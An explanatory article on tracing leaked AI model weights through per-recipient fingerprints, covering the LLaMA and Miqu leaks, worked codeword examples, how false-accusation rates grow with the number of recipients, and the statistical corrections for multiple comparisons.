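# False accusations when leaked model weights are checked against many recipients' fingerprints

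## Per-recipient fingerprints and the ways a match can be false

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it or pass it on without the developer's help. A developer who gives weights to several recipients can make each copy slightly different, to trace a leaked copy to the recipient it was given to. This deliberate difference is called a fingerprint, or in many papers a watermark. Tracing can miss the source of a leak, or it can lead to the accusation of a recipient who had nothing to do with it. Each additional recipient checked adds another chance of a false accusation.

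Developers give out model weights for ordinary reasons. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) mentions organisations that want a model on their own servers to keep sensitive data in-house. Phones and laptops also run models locally, and *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites Apple Intelligence and Galaxy AI as examples. Researchers want weights to study, and early customers want to try a model before its release.

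When such a model turns up in public, proof of ownership shows that somebody leaked it but not who, because every recipient had the same model. To find the source, the developer needs something that differs between copies.

### LLaMA and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that the AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked version with one that Meta had distributed and found them identical. This established that the leaked model was Meta's, but it also meant that the weights offered no way to tell those two copies apart.

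A clue to the leaker's identity lay outside the weights. Shawn Presser, an engineer who downloaded the files early, said in an interview transcript posted under the name shawwn that the leaker had left their download link from Meta in the bundle, and that the link still worked. Presser thought Meta could find the matching link in its list of issued links, though this was a guess about how Meta's approval system worked. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* put the leaker's unique identifier "in the leaked model", which is wrong if Presser's account is right. The difference matters because a more careful leaker would have deleted the link. In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved. That number of recipients is N in what follows.

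The second leak involved a marked copy. On or about 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model without explanation to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The file list for *miqu-1-70b* has three quantized versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory; at 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would fill about 140 gigabytes. The rounding changes most weights slightly, which can weaken a fingerprint made of small differences between weights.

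Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, blamed the upload on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post on X on 31 January, which Dataconomy reproduced. VentureBeat has the fullest text of the post, in which Mensch calls the leaked files "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model".

The public record does not show whether the watermark identified the customer behind the leak. Mensch did not name the customer. He also did not say that the watermark differed from customer to customer or that it had led Mistral to this one, and neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported either claim. His statement is just as consistent with a single mark shared by all the early copies. Mistral had given the model to only "a few selected customers", so it might have found the source from its own records or by asking. The case is still good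 evidence that companies mark the copies they hand out.

### One tracing, step by step

Suppose a developer gives a model to four companies: Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson.

The developer first assigns each company a codeword, a string of bits that its fingerprint will encode. Eight bits allow 256 different strings, and the developer picks four of them so that any two differ in exactly four places. Real systems can use longer codewords, and Zhang and colleagues use up to 28 bits, enough for over 268 million distinct copies. Other systems draw the codewords at random using Tardos codes, which are designed to work even when a coalition (several recipients acting together) combines its copies to hide the source.

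Next the developer builds each codeword into a copy of the weights. An early method comes from Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, who worked with small image classifiers. They train each recipient's copy a little further while minimising

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw).

Here L₀ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model accurate, and w is a list of averaged weights from the chosen layer. X is a secret random matrix and f is the recipient's fingerprint. MSE is the mean squared error between Xw and f, and γ sets how strongly training pushes Xw toward f. The copy's weights look ordinary, but multiplying w by X approximately recovers the fingerprint.

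Training every copy separately takes a lot of computation when there are many recipients. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training a set of add-on modules once, with a marked and a clean version for each bit. To make Cedar's copy, the developer inserts the marked module wherever Cedar's codeword has a 1 and the clean module wherever it has a 0. Each marked module gives a telltale response to its own secret input, called a trigger. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a third approach that needs no training. It reorders and rescales the weights in ways that cancel out, so the copies contain different numbers but compute exactly the same function.

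When a suspect model later appears, the developer may have its files or may only be able to query a service that runs it. Whoever runs the model may also have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on new data, usually to fit it to a particular task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, including those that carry the fingerprint, and Chen and colleagues point out that both honest users and thieves do it.

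How the developer reads a fingerprint depends on whether it has the suspect model's files. With the files, Chen and colleagues multiply the model's weights by X and correlate the result with the patterns from which they built the fingerprints. Without them, Zhang and colleagues send the triggers one at a time and record a 1 for each telltale response and a 0 otherwise. Copies that differ only by reordered and rescaled weights respond identically to every query, so the developer needs the files to tell them apart. Triggers don't require the files, but they rely on memorised responses, which *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* warns often do not survive fine-tuning or quantization. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023), the owner first queries the suspect model to gather enough evidence to request access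 to the network, then uses the weights to strengthen the accusation.

Suppose the leaked copy was Cedar's, which carries the codeword 01010101, and fine-tuning has flipped one bit, so the developer reads 01010111. The developer scores every recipient by counting the positions where its codeword matches the reading. Cedar scores 7 out of 8, Alder and Birch score 5 each, and Damson scores 3.

The developer may decide whom to accuse by setting a threshold in advance, the score a recipient must reach before being accused. With a threshold of 7, the developer correctly accuses Cedar. Under a nearest-match rule, the developer accuses whoever scores highest, however low the score. Some systems combine the two, so the developer accuses the highest scorer only if that score reaches the threshold.

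### The wrong model and the wrong recipient

The same four codewords and threshold can produce two different mistakes. The table gives each company's score for three readings.

| Recipient | Codeword | Cedar's copy, one bit damaged (reads 01010111) | Cedar's copy, three bits damaged (reads 00110001) | Unrelated model (reads 10011011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 00001111 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Birch | 00110011 | 5 | **7** | 5 |
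| Cedar | 01010101 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| Damson | 10011001 | 3 | 5 | **7** |

In the last column, the suspect model comes from none of the four copies. Another company may have trained it, or a thief may have taken the unmarked original from the developer's servers. The reading procedure still returns eight bits, which happen to be close to Damson's codeword. Accusing Damson is a wrong-model error. A nearest-match rule cannot prevent this error because some recipient always has the highest score. For this reason, when Liu and colleagues work from a model's responses, they accept a decoded symbol only if it explains those responses better than the unmarked base model does.

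In the column before it, the suspect model really is a leaked copy of Cedar's, but damage has left its codeword closer to Birch's than to Cedar's. Accusing Birch is a wrong-recipient error. It comes with a missed detection, because Cedar, the actual source, falls short of the threshold. Liu and colleagues' test would be little help to Birch, because the suspect model does carry a fingerprint and the dispute is over whose it is.

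*FedOT* (2026) reports a false-accusation rate of 1.88% among five clients who had marked copies of an image generator. The test took 1,000 generated images from each client, read the mark in each image and named a source. Every image came from one of the five clients, so the 1.88% measures only how often the system named the wrong recipient, not how often it would blame a client for an image from an outside model. The test also read marks from single images, whereas an investigator with a leaked model could collect thousands of images or inspect the weights.

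A false accusation can also fall outside both categories, when the match is correct but the recipient didn't leak the copy. A match identifies only the copy, so showing who leaked it takes other evidence. In *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing system for networks that monitor satellite-navigation interference, the server that issues the copies also keeps them. If Cedar's copy leaked from such a server, the fingerprint would correctly identify the copy as Cedar's, but Cedar would be innocent.

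### One named innocent, or any innocent

Suppose an unrelated model produces eight random bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1, and the threshold for a match is 7 bits. Of the 256 possible readings, one agrees with Damson's codeword in all eight places and eight agree in exactly seven. Damson's chance of a false match, called the single-comparison false-match rate or p, is therefore 9 in 256, or 3.5%.

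The developer worries instead about how often checking an unrelated model against the whole list will lead to an accusation against some recipient. Each of the four codewords has nine dangerous readings. The codewords are far enough apart that these groups don't overlap, so 36 of the 256 readings lead to a false accusation. The false-accusation rate for the whole list is therefore 14.1%, four times the rate for Damson alone.

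Both numbers are correct, but they are not interchangeable. The 3.5% applies to a company that the developer singled out before seeing any scores. If the developer instead searches the whole list and finds that Damson matches, it would be misleading to report a 3.5% chance of a false match, because any of the three other companies could have matched instead.

The two numbers also differ under other rules. The last row of the table below assumes, for illustration, that fine-tuning has a one-in-four chance of flipping each bit of Cedar's codeword.

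| Suspect model and rule | One named innocent | Any innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model, threshold 7 | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Unrelated model, threshold 8 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Unrelated model, nearest match, ties broken at random | 25% | 100% |
| Cedar's damaged copy, threshold 7 | 1.8% | 5.3% |

Raising the threshold to 8 protects innocent companies, but Cedar then escapes if even one bit is damaged. In the last row only three companies are innocent, so the list-wide figure is three times the figure for a single company. With the damage in that row, Cedar has only a 37% chance of being caught, even at the lower threshold of 7.

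A published false-positive rate may apply to one innocent recipient or to all of them together. The 1.88% in *FedOT* is the chance that an image counts against any of the four clients who did not make it. For one particular innocent client, the average is a quarter of that, about 0.47%. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) instead sets thresholds that allow a 1% false-positive rate for each secret key, in tests where up to 16 entities each have their own key. These tests cover marks in model outputs rather than in weights. The paper cautions that a 1% rate per key does not guarantee a 1% rate of false attribution overall.

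## How false matches grow with the number of recipients

With four companies on the list, an unrelated model was four times as likely to produce a false accusation as it was to implicate one named company. For longer lists a short formula describes the growth. Suppose every innocent recipient has the same probability p of reaching the threshold, and one recipient's score gives no information about another's. A given innocent then stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p, and all N of them stay below it with probability (1 − p)^N. The list-wide false-accusation rate is the probability that at least one does not:

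1 − (1 − p)^N.

The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) applies the same reasoning to image watermarks, with users in place of recipients. If the suspect model is a leaked copy, one recipient on the list is its source, so N − 1 replaces N, which makes little difference on a long list.

When Np is small, the list-wide rate is close to Np, and doubling the list doubles the risk. The approximation is slightly too high, by about 5% of its value when Np is 0.1. It becomes inaccurate as Np approaches 1, because Np can exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. The table shows this for a single-comparison rate of 1%.

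| Recipients (N) | List-wide rate | Np |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.00 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 3.00 |

Np is also the exact expected number of innocent recipients who reach the threshold, however long the list is. If a developer with 300 recipients accuses everyone at or above the threshold, it will accuse three innocent recipients on average and has a 95.1% chance of accusing at least one.

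When Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) trace images to users' copies of an image generator in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, they accuse only the highest scorer above the threshold. At most one innocent recipient can then be accused, so the expected number of false accusations equals the list-wide rate. For an unrelated model checked against 300 recipients, that number drops from 3 to 0.95, but the chance of accusing an innocent recipient is still 95.1%.

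The formula gives 13.3% for Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson, slightly below the true 14.1%. No reading could match two of their codewords, so the true rate is the sum of the four chances, Np. If p is right, the list-wide rate can never exceed Np, because adding the chances counts any reading with two matches twice. Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) use this sum in *Spread them Apart* as their upper limit on the chance of wrongly attributing an image, and point out that it holds whether or not the matches are independent.

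N should count comparisons, which can outnumber recipients. One version of Pautov and colleagues' system reads three marks per user from each image. It also counts a reading as a match if almost every bit differs from the codeword, in case an attacker has flipped every bit. With fair random bits and equally strict limits for agreement and disagreement, this doubles p. If a match on any of the three marks were enough, an unrelated image would have up to 6,000 chances to match one of 1,000 users.

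Few measurements of p exist for marks in model weights. *LineageMark* (2026), a method for tracing who contributed to a derived model, tested 200 invalid keys and wrongly accepted one, a rate of 0.5%. A rival method, ELLMark, accepted 176 of the 200. If 0.5% were the true rate for an innocent recipient, the chance of at least one false match would be 4.9% with 10 recipients and 39% with 100. But one error in 200 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%, which would put the chance with 100 recipients between 1.3% and 94%. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) likewise notes that, for services with many customers, ordinary text is more likely to match a key when the checker accepts more keys.

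The number of trials needed to test p directly grows quickly with the number of recipients. To hold the list-wide rate to 1% with 1,000 recipients, p must be about one in 100,000, and confirming that with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 trials with no false matches. Developers therefore tend to calculate p from a model of how an innocent recipient's score behaves.

### Forty-eight bits and a one-in-a-million limit

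*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) includes a well-known calculation of this kind for a method of marking image generators. The researchers gave each user their own image decoder, the last part of the generator, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels. Every image from a decoder carried its user's random 48-bit codeword. The researchers read the codewords from images, but the counting is the same for 48 bits read from a model's weights.

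Each bit of the reading agrees with an innocent user's codeword with probability one half, like a coin toss. The number of matching bits, M, then follows a binomial distribution with an average of 24:

P(M = m) = C(48, m) / 2⁴⁸.

Here C(48, m) is the number of ways to choose which m bits match. For a threshold t, p is P(M ≥ t), the sum of these probabilities from m = t to 48. At a threshold of 41, about 88 million of the 281 trillion possible readings count as a match, so p is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 3.2 million. At 40, p is 1.7 in a million. If the developer checks one user and tolerates at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, 41 is the lowest threshold that meets that limit.

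The paper prints the formula with a strict inequality, M > t, which would put the threshold for one user at 40. The thresholds it reports, 41 for one user and 44 for 1,000, are correct for M ≥ t, the rule it uses to flag images.

To keep the list-wide rate of false matches at one in a million, the developer needs a threshold of 44 for 1,000 users and 46 for 100,000. If the threshold stayed at 41, the rate would rise to 0.03% for 1,000 users and 3% for 100,000. At that threshold, an innocent user is falsely matched once in 3.2 million individual checks, but about one in every 33 searches of a 100,000-user list would produce a false match. The last column of the table applies to a marked image in which 8% of the bits are wrong, and assumes that the bit errors are independent.

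| Recipients (N) | List-wide rate at threshold 41 | Threshold for one in a million | Typical highest innocent score | Chance that the true source reaches that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 41 | 24 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 42 | 29 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 43 | 32 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 44 | 35 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 45 | 37 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 3.1% | 46 | 39 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 26.8% | 47 | 40 | 9% |

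Over this range, each tenfold increase in the number of recipients requires one more matching bit. Beyond about 281 million recipients, even a perfect 48-bit match happens by chance too often to meet the limit.

### The highest innocent score

Multiplying the number of recipients by ten raises the list-wide rate of false matches almost tenfold, but it raises the best-matching innocent recipient's score by only a few bits, because higher scores quickly become rare. An innocent recipient is about a third as likely to match at least 36 bits as to match at least 35, and only about a sixteenth as likely to match at least 46 as to match at least 45.

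For a codeword of k random bits, a standard bound shows this pattern. The average highest score among N innocents is at most

k/2 + √(k · ln N / 2),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Going from 1,000 recipients to a million only doubles ln N, so the bound's distance above the halfway mark grows by about 41%.

The typical scores in the table are medians, so half of all unrelated readings produce a top score at least that high. If an image came from none of 100,000 users, about half the time at least one of them will still match it in 39 or more of 48 bits (81%). The chance that a particular user chosen in advance would score that high is less than one in 100,000. A report that "81% of the bits match" is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the list.

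The threshold must be well above the typical highest innocent score, because half of all unrelated readings reach or exceed that score. With 100,000 recipients, the one-in-a-million limit puts the threshold seven bits above it.

### Missed detections on long lists

The true source's score doesn't depend on how many other people received a copy. A leaked fingerprint with five damaged bits scores 43 out of 48 whether the list has 100 names or 100,000. That score is enough for an accusation on the shorter list, but the threshold on the longer one is 46, so the developer misses the source. Raising the threshold as the list grows reduces false accusations at the expense of more missed detections.

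Fernandez and colleagues measured this on images by making 1,000 decoders with random codewords and generating 100 images from each. They named the highest-scoring user if that score reached the threshold. For longer lists, they added codewords belonging to users who had generated nothing. With 100,000 users and a list-wide limit of one in a million on false matches, they identified the right user for 98% of unmodified images. When they cropped each image to half, brightened it and compressed it as a JPEG, the figure fell to 40%.

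Those edits left 92% of the bits correct on average, hence the 8% error rate in the table. The calculated chance of catching the source at 100,000 users is 25%, well below the measured 40%, probably because the errors are clustered in certain images. The researchers note that some images, such as very uniform ones, are harder to mark. If those images contain a large share of the errors, the others have an error rate below 8%.

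No innocent user was ever named. With a threshold of 46 matching bits out of 48, the reading can differ from the accused user's codeword in at most two places. The innocent codeword most similar to the source's typically differs from it in nine places, so at least seven of those nine bits would have to flip to incriminate that user. That much damage nearly always produces a reading that matches no codeword well enough, so neither the source nor an innocent user is accused. However, among 100,000 random codewords, about four pairs would agree in at least 44 bits, and much less damage could incriminate an innocent user in one of those pairs.

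The paper suggests that a 40% detection rate per image may still deter misuse, because a user who makes three images would be caught about 80% of the time. This assumes that detection fails independently for each image. Each additional image also requires another search of the whole list, so a developer who makes an accusation after any single match should count those searches in N.

A longer codeword can tolerate more wrong bits at about the same risk of a false match. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, tested 64-bit marks in images with a threshold of 90%, or 58 matching bits. If bits are random, an innocent recipient has a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹² of matching at least 58 of 64, almost the same as for 46 of 48, yet the longer mark allows six wrong bits instead of two. But the extra bits must be readable. When Jiang and colleagues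 went from 64 bits to 80, average detection and attribution fell slightly, and they suspect that their marking method works less well with longer codewords.

They also chose each new user's codeword to be as different as possible from the existing ones, which helps to avoid pairs that happen to be similar. They prove that if the threshold is high enough relative to the similarity of the closest codewords, a reading that reaches the threshold for its true source can't be closer to anyone else. In their main test, with 100,000 users, the threshold was 0.90, just above the 0.89 that the proof requires.

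Their false-detection rate stayed close to zero as they varied the list from 10 users to a million. This isn't evidence against the growth formula, because the test was far too small to show the growth. They used 1,000 images that no AI had generated. Even with a million users, the formula predicts only a 4.5 in a million chance that a given image will falsely match anyone on the list, or 0.0045 expected false detections in the whole test.

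*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) shows a clearer drawback to lengthening the list. It simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again extended the list with users who had written nothing. The mark was in the choice of tokens, so this too was a test of outputs. The paper tested two marking methods. In the first, from Aaronson and Kirchner, a secret key steers the random choice of each token. In the second, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the key selects a "green" part of the vocabulary, and the method makes those tokens more likely.

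With a list-wide limit of one in a million, the first method identified the right user for 61% of texts when there were 10 users and 46% when there were 10,000. The second method's rate fell from 69% to 55%. Each tenfold increase in users lowered the rate by about five percentage points. As with the images, no flagged text was matched to the wrong user. The paper gives a figure of 50% for 100,000 users, but its tables stop at 10,000.

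Those results are consistent with the arithmetic. A limit of one in a million with 10 users requires p to be about one in ten million, and so does a limit of one in a thousand with 10,000 users. If the source's chance of escaping depends only on p, the two settings should catch the same share of texts. The shares are nearly equal, at 61% and 62% for the first method and 69% and 68% for the second. A developer with a long list can therefore match the detection rate of a short list only by tolerating more false accusations or improving the fingerprint.

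### Separate marks for the model and the recipient

So far, one set of bits has had to establish both that the suspect is the developer's and whose copy it is. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, argue that this double duty causes the trouble. In the text watermarks they examine, every token helps to encode a user's identity. The checker scores the text against each identity and declares it watermarked if the best score reaches the threshold. An unmarked text thus gets as many chances to pass as there are identities, and the authors derive a bound on its false-detection rate:

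1 − (1 − q)^K.

K is the number of identities, and q is an upper bound on the false-match rate for a single identity. This bound shrinks as the text gets longer or the threshold rises. The formula is the same as the growth formula, with q in place of p. The overall bound rises roughly in proportion to K at first and then levels off, although the paper describes the growth as exponential.

The paper's value for q is also very loose. For 200 tokens and a threshold of 1.6, it is 10%, while an earlier line of the same proof gives about five in a trillion. The paper uses the looser value to argue that, at that length and threshold, separate marks are worthwhile with as few as four identities if half the tokens go to each job. With the sharper value, the minimum is around 440,000 identities. The paper's experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

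The experiments used text from Guanaco-7B, a small language model, with marked and unmarked samples mixed in proportions from 0% to 100%. The thresholds were tuned on half the samples, and the results were averaged over all the mixtures. As the number of identities increased from 20 to 2,000, the share of unmarked texts that the checker wrongly flagged rose from 17.8% to 29.5%. Overall accuracy, which counts a marked text as correct only if the checker picks the right identity, fell from 82.4% to 72.1%.

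When the number of identities rose a hundredfold, false detections rose by far less, partly because the authors retuned the threshold for each list size, which shifted some of the errors to missed detections. The false-detection rates are high even with the fewest identities because the authors tuned for performance on the mixed samples instead of capping false positives at a tiny value. The measurements are also noisy. With 1,000 identities, the false-detection rate was 23.1% in one experiment and 28.9% in another.

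One proposed remedy, called a dual watermark, divides the tokens between two jobs. A calculation on the preceding tokens decides whether the next one carries a mark common to all users or helps to encode the individual identity. The checker first tests for the common mark, which takes a single comparison however many users there are, and looks for the best-matching identity only if the text passes. With 1,000 identities and half the tokens assigned to each job, false detections fell from 23.1% to 10.9%. In a hybrid version, the best-matching identity must also reach a separate threshold. This version's false-detection rate showed no upward trend as the number of identities grew, and was 17.3% with 20 identities and 9.5% with 2,000.

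Identification is weaker because only half the tokens now carry the identity. Overall accuracy fell from 75.4% to 71.5% with the dual watermark. The hybrid was less accurate overall than the single mark at every list size tested.

The common mark addresses wrong-model errors but not wrong-recipient errors. Fu and Russell's figures suggest that splitting the tokens made wrong-recipient errors more frequent. Fu and Russell report one accuracy for deciding whether a text is marked and another that also requires the right identity. The difference is the share of texts that the checker correctly recognised as marked but credited to the wrong user. This share was 10.3% with the single mark and 18.8% with the dual watermark. In the hybrid version, it rose from 10.1% to 20.4% as the list grew from 20 identities to 2,000, even though false detections of unmarked text did not increase.

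The drawback depends on the marking method. Applying the same split to a watermark that favours particular parts of the vocabulary cut false detections from 12.0% to 1.8% and raised overall accuracy from 88.3% to 91.0%. The share credited to the wrong user rose only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.9%.

A developer could do the same with weights by putting one shared mark in every copy and a different fingerprint in each. Once a real copy has leaked, the shared mark would do little to protect an innocent recipient, as with Liu and colleagues' comparison with the unmarked base model. Developers therefore need to measure the two errors separately, as *BlackCATT* (2026) does for models that several data owners train together. Its tests allowed a false-accusation rate of 10%, and both kinds of error stayed below that limit.

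## Statistical corrections for many comparisons

One way to find the 44-bit threshold for 1,000 recipients is to divide the tolerated list-wide rate, one in a million, by the number of recipients and use the result as the limit for each comparison. This is called the Bonferroni correction. Other corrections give different guarantees, and all of them start from p-values.

A recipient's p-value is the probability that an innocent recipient would score at least as high as this one. In the example with Alder, Birch, Cedar and Damson, a score of 7 from an unrelated model has a p-value of 3.5%. The p-value is calculated from the observed score, unlike the single-comparison rate p, which depends on a threshold the developer fixed in advance. If the developer has calculated the p-value correctly, an innocent recipient has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 5% or less, and at most a 1% chance of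 1% or less. The chance that a recipient is innocent also depends on how likely they were to be the source before the test, so a p-value of 1% does not mean a 1% chance of innocence.

### Four procedures on one list

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recipients and tolerates an error rate of 5%.

- **Bonferroni:** accuse everyone whose p-value is at most 0.05/N, here 50 in a million. The chance of accusing any innocent recipient is then at most 5%, and the expected number of innocents accused is at most 0.05.
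- **Šidák:** solve the growth formula for p, which gives a limit of 1 − 0.95^(1/N), or 51.29 in a million. If all the recipients are innocent and their scores are independent, the list-wide rate is exactly 5%.
- **Holm:** sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the first with 0.05/N, the second with 0.05/(N − 1) and so on, and stop at the first failure. This also keeps the list-wide rate at or below 5%, whoever is guilty.
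- **Benjamini–Hochberg:** sort the p-values, find the last rank k at which the p-value is at most k × 0.05/N, and accuse everyone up to that rank. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of innocents among the accused, which counts as zero when there are no accusations.

The table applies the corrections to an invented list of p-values. All values are in millionths, and bold marks an accusation. The 993 p-values that follow are spread evenly up to 1, as expected for innocent recipients.

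| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Šidák limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | **50** | **51.29** | **50.00** | **50** |
| 2 | 20 | **50** | **51.29** | **50.05** | **100** |
| 3 | 50.08 | 50 | **51.29** | **50.10** | **150** |
| 4 | 51 | 50 | **51.29** | 50.15 | **200** |
| 5 | 260 | 50 | 51.29 | 50.20 | **250** |
| 6 | 280 | 50 | 51.29 | 50.25 | **300** |
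| 7 | 1,006 | 50 | 51.29 | 50.30 | 350 |
| Accused | | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm give different results here only because the third and fourth p-values were chosen carefully. On a real list, the three procedures will nearly always lead to accusations against the same recipients.

Holm's first limit is the same as Bonferroni's, so Holm's method produces an accusation only when Bonferroni's does. If only one recipient leaked the model, Holm's looser later limits cannot help catch that recipient and can only add accusations against innocent recipients. The later limits are useful when a coalition is guilty and one member has already been caught. Even then, the gain is small. With 1,000 recipients, the limit rises by 1% after ten accusations and doubles only after 500.

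Benjamini–Hochberg differs much more because it limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of innocent recipients among those accused. If nobody on the list is guilty, that share is 100% when anyone is accused and zero otherwise, so its expected value equals the chance of making any accusation. A 5% false discovery rate therefore gives the same protection against wrong-model errors as a 5% list-wide rate.

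The two guarantees differ once a guilty recipient is on the list. Suppose one source has a p-value near zero and the other 999 recipients are innocent, with independent scores. The source takes rank 1, so the p-value limit for the best-scoring innocent recipient is 100 in a million instead of 50. The chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient is then 9.6%. With a coalition of ten equally obvious sources, it is 42%.

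### Which error rate suits an accusation

The main argument for the list-wide rate is that a false accusation harms a particular company, and correctly accusing nine others does not undo that harm. It is also easy to explain to the accused that a search like this one would accuse an innocent party at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that controlling this rate leads to more missed detections on long lists. The rate also doesn't distinguish a search that accuses ten innocent parties from one that accuses a single innocent party, since each counts as one error.

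Bonferroni limits both the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient and the expected number of innocent recipients accused. This is a good reason to prefer it to Holm or Šidák when all three would accuse almost the same recipients.

A false discovery rate makes sense if a match only opens an inquiry, such as a search of download logs. An investigator can work with a list on which 5% of the names are wrong on average, and will find more members of a coalition this way. It is awkward as a standard for accusation because whether one recipient is accused depends on the scores of others. The fifth recipient in the table has a p-value above its own limit, and is accused under Benjamini–Hochberg only because the sixth recipient's p-value is below its limit. If the sixth p-value had been 310, neither would have been accused. A developer could also loosen the limits by adding recipients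 already known to have leaked.

An uncorrected single-comparison rate suits only a recipient whom the developer singled out before seeing any scores.

The list-wide rate is the better standard for a public or legal accusation, but a 5% limit on it is lax. The one-in-a-million limit that Fernandez and colleagues used for images is 50,000 times stricter. Designers of Tardos codes also start from a tolerated list-wide rate, but they divide it among recipients when constructing the code.

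### When recipients' scores are correlated

The developer computes every recipient's score from the same suspect model, so the scores are rarely independent. Bonferroni is still valid, because if each of N recipients has a false accusation probability of p, the chance of at least one false accusation never exceeds Np. Holm's correction is also valid however the scores depend on each other.

The Šidák correction uses (1 − p)^N as the chance of no false match among N recipients, which assumes that matches are independent. This gave a slightly low false accusation rate for the four companies, because their matches excluded one another. With 1,000 recipients whose matches also exclude one another, Šidák's limit would allow a list-wide rate of 5.13% instead of 5%, a difference that hardly matters.

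Positive correlation has a larger effect. Suppose the 1,000 recipients fall into 100 independent groups of ten, and the codewords within a group are so similar that an unrelated model matches either all ten or none. At Bonferroni's limit of 50 in a million, the list-wide rate is 0.5%, compared with 4.9% for 1,000 independent recipients. The expected number of innocent recipients accused is 0.05 in both cases, because false matches are a tenth as frequent with the groups but implicate ten recipients at once.

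A developer who noticed the low list-wide rate might relax the limit to 513 in a million to bring the rate back to 5%, but the expected number of innocent recipients accused would then rise to 0.51. Correlation is therefore a poor reason to loosen the limit unless the developer accuses at most one recipient per search.

Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent scores and some forms of positive correlation. Under the worst dependence among 1,000 scores, a nominal 5% false discovery rate could reach 37%. A version whose guarantee holds under any dependence divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Under this version, only the first recipient on the invented list would be accused, compared with two under Bonferroni.

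### Comparisons that are easy to forget

All of these corrections need a count of the comparisons, which may be larger than the number of recipients. Forensic scientists have the same problem. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) counts the comparisons behind a single finding that a tool cut a wire. The examiner makes a test cut with the tool, then slides the wire's surface along the cut to look for matching scratches. A 2-millimetre wire fits 7.5 times along a 15-millimetre blade, and the blade has two sides, so there are at least 15 separate comparisons. An algorithm that shifts a digital scan one pixel at a time makes about 40,000 comparisons, but these are far from independent because neighbouring positions share most of their data.

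Vanderplas and colleagues found no error-rate studies of wire cuts, so they pooled a 2% error rate per comparison from three firearms studies of similar marks. At that rate, 15 independent comparisons would produce at least one false match 26% of the time. Searching a database also raises this risk because it adds comparisons. Vanderplas and colleagues cite Brandon Mayfield, who was wrongly accused over the 2004 Madrid train bombings after a search of a very large fingerprint database. The database was large enough to contain an unusually close print from the wrong person.

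The most obvious way a developer tracing a leak can multiply comparisons is by screening many suspect models. Checking 10,000 public models against 1,000 recipients makes ten million comparisons. If the developer corrects only for the number of recipients and allows each comparison a 50-in-a-million chance of a false match, it should expect 500 false matches, spread over nearly 490 innocent models. To keep the chance of any false match in the whole screening to 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a limit of five in a billion per comparison. With random 48-bit codewords, this raises the threshold from 38 matching bits to 44.

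A developer who scores a model in five ways and reports whichever gives a match makes five times as many comparisons. The methods will often agree, so the error rate should rise less than fivefold, but multiplying by five is safe. If the model may have lost some layers, the developer may also slide a fingerprint along those that remain. Each position tried is another comparison, as it is when sliding the wire along the blade.

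Checking a score repeatedly during a test is a less obvious form of multiple comparison. Suppose a developer sends a suspect model eight triggers and checks Damson's score once, at the end. With a limit of 5%, the threshold is 7 matches and the false-match rate is 3.5%, as before. A developer who instead checks after every trigger, and stops at the first p-value of 5% or less, will also accuse Damson if the first five answers all match. This raises the false-match rate to 13 in 256, or 5.1%, even though the maximum is still eight triggers. With unlimited triggers, the developer would accuse any innocent recipient, because chance alone would eventually take the running p-value below any fixed limit. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of triggers in advance. Alternatively, the developer can divide the tolerated error among the planned checks.

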